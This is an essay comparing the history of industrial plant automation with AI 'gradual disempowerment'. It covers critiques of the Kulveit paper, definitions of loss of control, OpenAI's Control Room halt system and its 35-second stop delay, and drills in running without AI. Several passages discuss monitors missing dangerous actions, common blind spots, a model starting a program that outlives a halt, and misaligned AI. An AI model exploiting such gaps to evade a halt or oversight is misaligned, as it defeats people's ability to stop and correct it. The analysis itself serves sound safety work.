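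The argument begins with two reasons why economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today. People steer these systems on purpose, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and the systems cannot work without people. Companies need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them. In the United States, pay for labour is about 60% of GDP and consumer spending is about 70%. Most economic activity therefore involves people working for other people, so it takes their wishes into account without anyone having to arrange it.

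If AI can do the work better or more cheaply, companies and governments need people less. Workers earn less, so they have less to spend and less influence over what companies make. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to please its citizens. Companies that have grown rich on AI can influence laws and public opinion, which makes the change harder to reverse. Companies that insist on close human oversight fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues add that even the expectation of automation discourages people from learning a skill and firms from teaching it, which makes AI more necessary.

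"Gradual Disempowerment" describes two possible results. In relative disempowerment, people stay prosperous but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to obtain basic necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and materials.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI may differ from earlier automation because earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to more complex work. A calculator still needed someone who knew what to calculate, whereas AI may be able to decide what to calculate and then do it.

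Plant history supports parts of this argument. At Thunder Bay, Cargill had to consider its grain workers' wishes partly because a shift needed about sixty of them. Automation halved that number, and the union feared that managers could keep the terminal running during a strike. This is a small example of the mechanism Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which people lose influence as institutions need their work less.

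This history does not establish their conclusion. An operator who lost direct control of a valve still earned a wage, voted and bought petrol. Managers still decided what the plant would make, and customers decided whether to buy it. The catastrophe depends on people becoming unnecessary in most kinds of work at once, and we can't learn from any plant what would happen then.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that people will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with independent AI systems. If these teams win because they are more efficient, but what they produce reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from what people want while people are still doing it. Operators who relied on printed guides they could not check were in a similar but milder position.

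### Would anyone notice and stop it?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay written after a couple of days with the paper, makes several of the best objections to it. It accepts that wages may disappear, but points out that people would still own the capital. AI systems could invest that capital for them, and governments could tax the earnings. The likely result, the essay argues, is that a few people become extremely powerful. For everyone to lose power, the AI would probably have to be misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals its owners did not share. The essay's rough guess is that disempowerment of all humans despite well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

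Plant history fits this objection well, because much of the power that operators lost went to engineers and managers.

But owners might not keep their power indefinitely. In an interview published by the podcaster Robert Wilbin, a guest compares future owners to kings who formally own everything but decide very little. He thinks others might not respect the property rights of people who neither produce anything nor make the decisions. Kings are an awkward example because several lost power through war or execution rather than gradually. A refinery's shareholders cannot run it either, but they still receive the profits because courts enforce their rights. The disagreement is largely about whether governments would keep protecting owners they no longer needed.

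The essay also argues that handing decisions to a competent, well-aligned AI could be a very good outcome. Experience in plants supports this for narrow tasks. At Luling, for example, nobody is seeking to bring back hand control of the gas flow.

The last important objection is that a gradual problem leaves time to respond. Plants did respond to the problem of confusing alarms, but slowly. Bainbridge warned about it in 1983, the Milford Haven refinery exploded in 1994, and EEMUA published its guidelines in 1999. That sixteen-year delay was tolerable when the worst result was an accident at one site, but it would be less so if the people who noticed the problem were losing the means to correct it.

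*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how institutions might come to see human deliberation as slow and costly, and so delegate more. People might then lose the ability to make the decisions themselves, and so be unable to challenge the results. Plant history supports the first half of this chain better than the second, because operators who had never written a line of the control program still challenged it constantly by switching loops to manual.

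In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios include only the feedback that speeds a trend up and leave out the conflict and organised resistance that major technologies provoke. He borrows an image from the writer Roland, in which technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

Operators and their unions resisted, with mixed results. At Thunder Bay, a strike and the negotiations after it got union members into the control room, but the terminal was still automated. International Paper's operators often ran processes by hand instead of leaving them to the supervisory computers, but the company later built Mansfield anyway. Jedlička is right that forecasts should include resistance, but in these cases resistance changed the terms of automation more often than it stopped automation.

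### Control as reaching goals

It is possible to lose the valve and still be in control. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They list four requirements:

- the ability to set goals and change them later
- a working cycle of sensing, deciding and acting
- enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way
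- subsystems whose goals fit those of the whole

Chin and colleagues add that control exists at several levels, so losing it at a low level doesn't necessarily mean losing it at a higher one. Whether control has been lost also depends on whose goals are in question.

By this definition, Monsanto gained control at Luling when its computer began setting the gas flow, because the company wanted ammonia and could now make it more steadily. The operators at Three Mile Island could work the pumps by hand, but they were not in control because their instruments misled them about the state of the reactor. When managers at Tiger Creek took away the cost data, workers could no longer choose the most profitable way to run the process, which was a more important loss than losing a valve.

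Through most of the history of plant control, companies became better at reaching their goals, while operators had less say over how to reach them and sometimes over what the goals were.

The definition is less helpful when a subsystem stops doing what its owner wants. A company that can reach its goals only through one program is in control only while that program works as intended. Direct control of the valve is then a backup, though it looks useless until someone needs it.

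*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts a loss of control as permanent only when people have lost both meaningful influence and every realistic means of regaining it. They may still hold formal authority after losing both. A refinery that cannot return to hand valves is far from this point, because its owners can hire a contractor to replace the control system during a planned shutdown. They would be in a worse position if AI systems also ran the contractor, the regulator and the court that would hear any dispute.

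### How AI differs from a plant controller

A plant controller has a numerical target, readings that show whether it is meeting the target, known limits and a separate shutdown system. People choose what the plant makes.

General AI systems usually have these advantages to a lesser degree, if at all. They take instructions in ordinary language and work on many kinds of tasks, and it may take years to learn whether their advice was good. They can also reach a goal by a plan that nobody specified. The program at Yokkaichi surprised its operators too, but it controlled only two valves.

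The limits are also harder to find. An engineer can calculate the pressure at which a vessel will burst, but there is no comparable calculation for a language model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, describes safety cases (structured, evidence-based arguments about a system's risks) as an "aspirational north star". The company doubts that it can easily make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

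For these reasons, the good record of automated plants is only mild reassurance about AI. Other differences make AI handovers easier to undo. Restoring hand control to a refinery might mean rebuilding part of it, while an office that gives up an AI system mainly needs people who remember the work. Most of those people have not yet retired, unlike the operators who learned on pneumatic panels. A worker can also ask a language model to explain its advice and then check the explanation, which nobody could do with a pneumatic controller. All but the last of these advantages will fade as experienced people leave and nobody updates the old procedures.

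### A 35-second halt and a plant trip

AI companies have begun to build separate systems for stopping their models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes layers of protection that begin during research and continue after release. Control Room, the system that can stop research jobs, is the closest of these protections to a plant trip.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains how OpenAI's Control Room works. Monitoring models read a model's reasoning and actions during a research job. If they find a serious problem, the monitoring system sends the job's ID to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and rejects the request if it doesn't. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because the software keeps a temporary copy of the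 permissions, which may be slightly out of date. OpenAI wants to make the stop immediate.

| | Plant trip | Control Room |
|---|---|---|
| What sets it off | A measurement crosses a fixed limit | Monitoring models judge that something is wrong |
| How fast it acts | At Three Mile Island, two seconds for the turbine and eight for the reactor, from the moment the pumps stopped | Up to 35 seconds from the order to stop |
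| If the protective system fails | Many faults stop the plant | It refuses requests until service returns |
| What it covers | Usually one hazard | All of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, but not its public services, which have other arrangements |

The times in the table are not directly comparable, because the clock for Control Room starts only when someone or something has decided to stop the job. What matters is

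time to stop = time to notice + time to decide + up to 35 seconds

OpenAI has shortened the first two steps for some events. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞, reports that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. This is close to a true trip, because reaching the internet is a definite event and not a matter of judgment.

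Thirty-five seconds is too short for most human work, but a computer can do a lot in that time. A model that writes 50 words a second could produce 1,750 words, which is enough for a small program. If the model had already started that program on another machine, refusing its next request would not by itself stop the program. Nuclear reactors have a similar problem, because their fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down.

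The speed of the halt is also worth little if the monitor misses the problem. Suppose it misses one dangerous action in ten. The probability of failure on demand is then at least 0.1, which is too high even for SIL 1, the lowest level for a plant's shutdown system. A second monitor that also misses one in ten would cut this to 0.01 if the two made independent mistakes. If half of their misses had a common cause, the result would be

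(0.5 × 0.1)² + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.0525

or about one dangerous action in nineteen. Two language models trained on much the same text could well have blind spots in common. A plant avoids some of this by using a pressure switch that knows nothing about the controller's calculations, and AI developers need more checks of that kind.

Stopping must also be safe. Engineers design a chemical plant so that it can sit with its valves in the positions their springs return them to. OpenAI loses time and money when a research job is halted, but nobody else depends on the job from minute to minute. A sudden stop would be more serious for a hospital that relied on AI to schedule its operating theatres. The more people depend on a system, the harder it is to use the override, even if the button works.

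### Seventy-two hours without AI

To keep the override usable, one proposal would require organizations to prove in drills that they can run for 72 hours without AI. In a chemical plant, operators would switch off the AI systems that optimize the unit and sort its alarms, but leave the ordinary control loops and the shutdown system on.

During the drill, the company would measure how long operators took to steady the unit, perhaps against a target of 30 minutes, and how many more mistakes they made than usual. It would also record what share of its staff had ever taken part. When the AI returned after the drill, it would at first serve only as an adviser, while operators kept making the decisions and compared their choices with its recommendations.

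The drills need not cost much. Suppose an AI system saves a unit $1 million a year. Two drills take 144 hours, or 1.6% of the year, so the company gives up about $16,000 of savings. Keeping enough staff to pass the drills costs more. If the unit needs two more operators on each shift when the AI is off, a plant with five crews has to employ ten extra people all year. At $100,000 each, they would cost as much as the AI saves. The company could train engineers and office staff to fill in instead, but they would need regular practice.

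A drill would therefore show managers a drawback they could otherwise easily overlook. This is probably the best reason to hold one, and also why many companies would resist a rule requiring drills.

Passing the drill would prove less than it seems to. If managers announce the date, the best operators will be on shift and the unit will be in good condition. Three uneventful days test little, because differences in skill mostly show up when something goes wrong. Adding a real fault to a hazardous unit would be reckless, so the harder part of the drill should be run on a simulator. Even a long run of passes is limited evidence, because an organization that would fail one drill in four still has about a 6% chance of passing ten in a row (0.75¹⁰).

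Some kinds of dependence take longer to appear than a three-day drill without AI. A plant can run for that long on its stocks and existing maintenance plan, and a software company can postpone difficult repairs until the AI is back. A drill at one company also leaves its suppliers' AI running, whereas a failure at a large AI provider might affect the company and its suppliers on the same day.

Someone would also have to decide what counts as AI. A refinery could not run for 72 hours without PID controllers, and nobody thinks it should have to. Model predictive control is harder to classify because it plans ahead and chooses setpoints but contains nothing most people would now call AI. A sensible rule would depend on what the system decides and how far its failure could spread, rather than on whether its maker calls it AI.

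The drill tests whether people can do the work, but not whether they still choose its purpose. A company could pass by running for three days on production targets that an AI had set the week before. To test for that, the drill would have to require managers to set the targets themselves and explain why they chose them.
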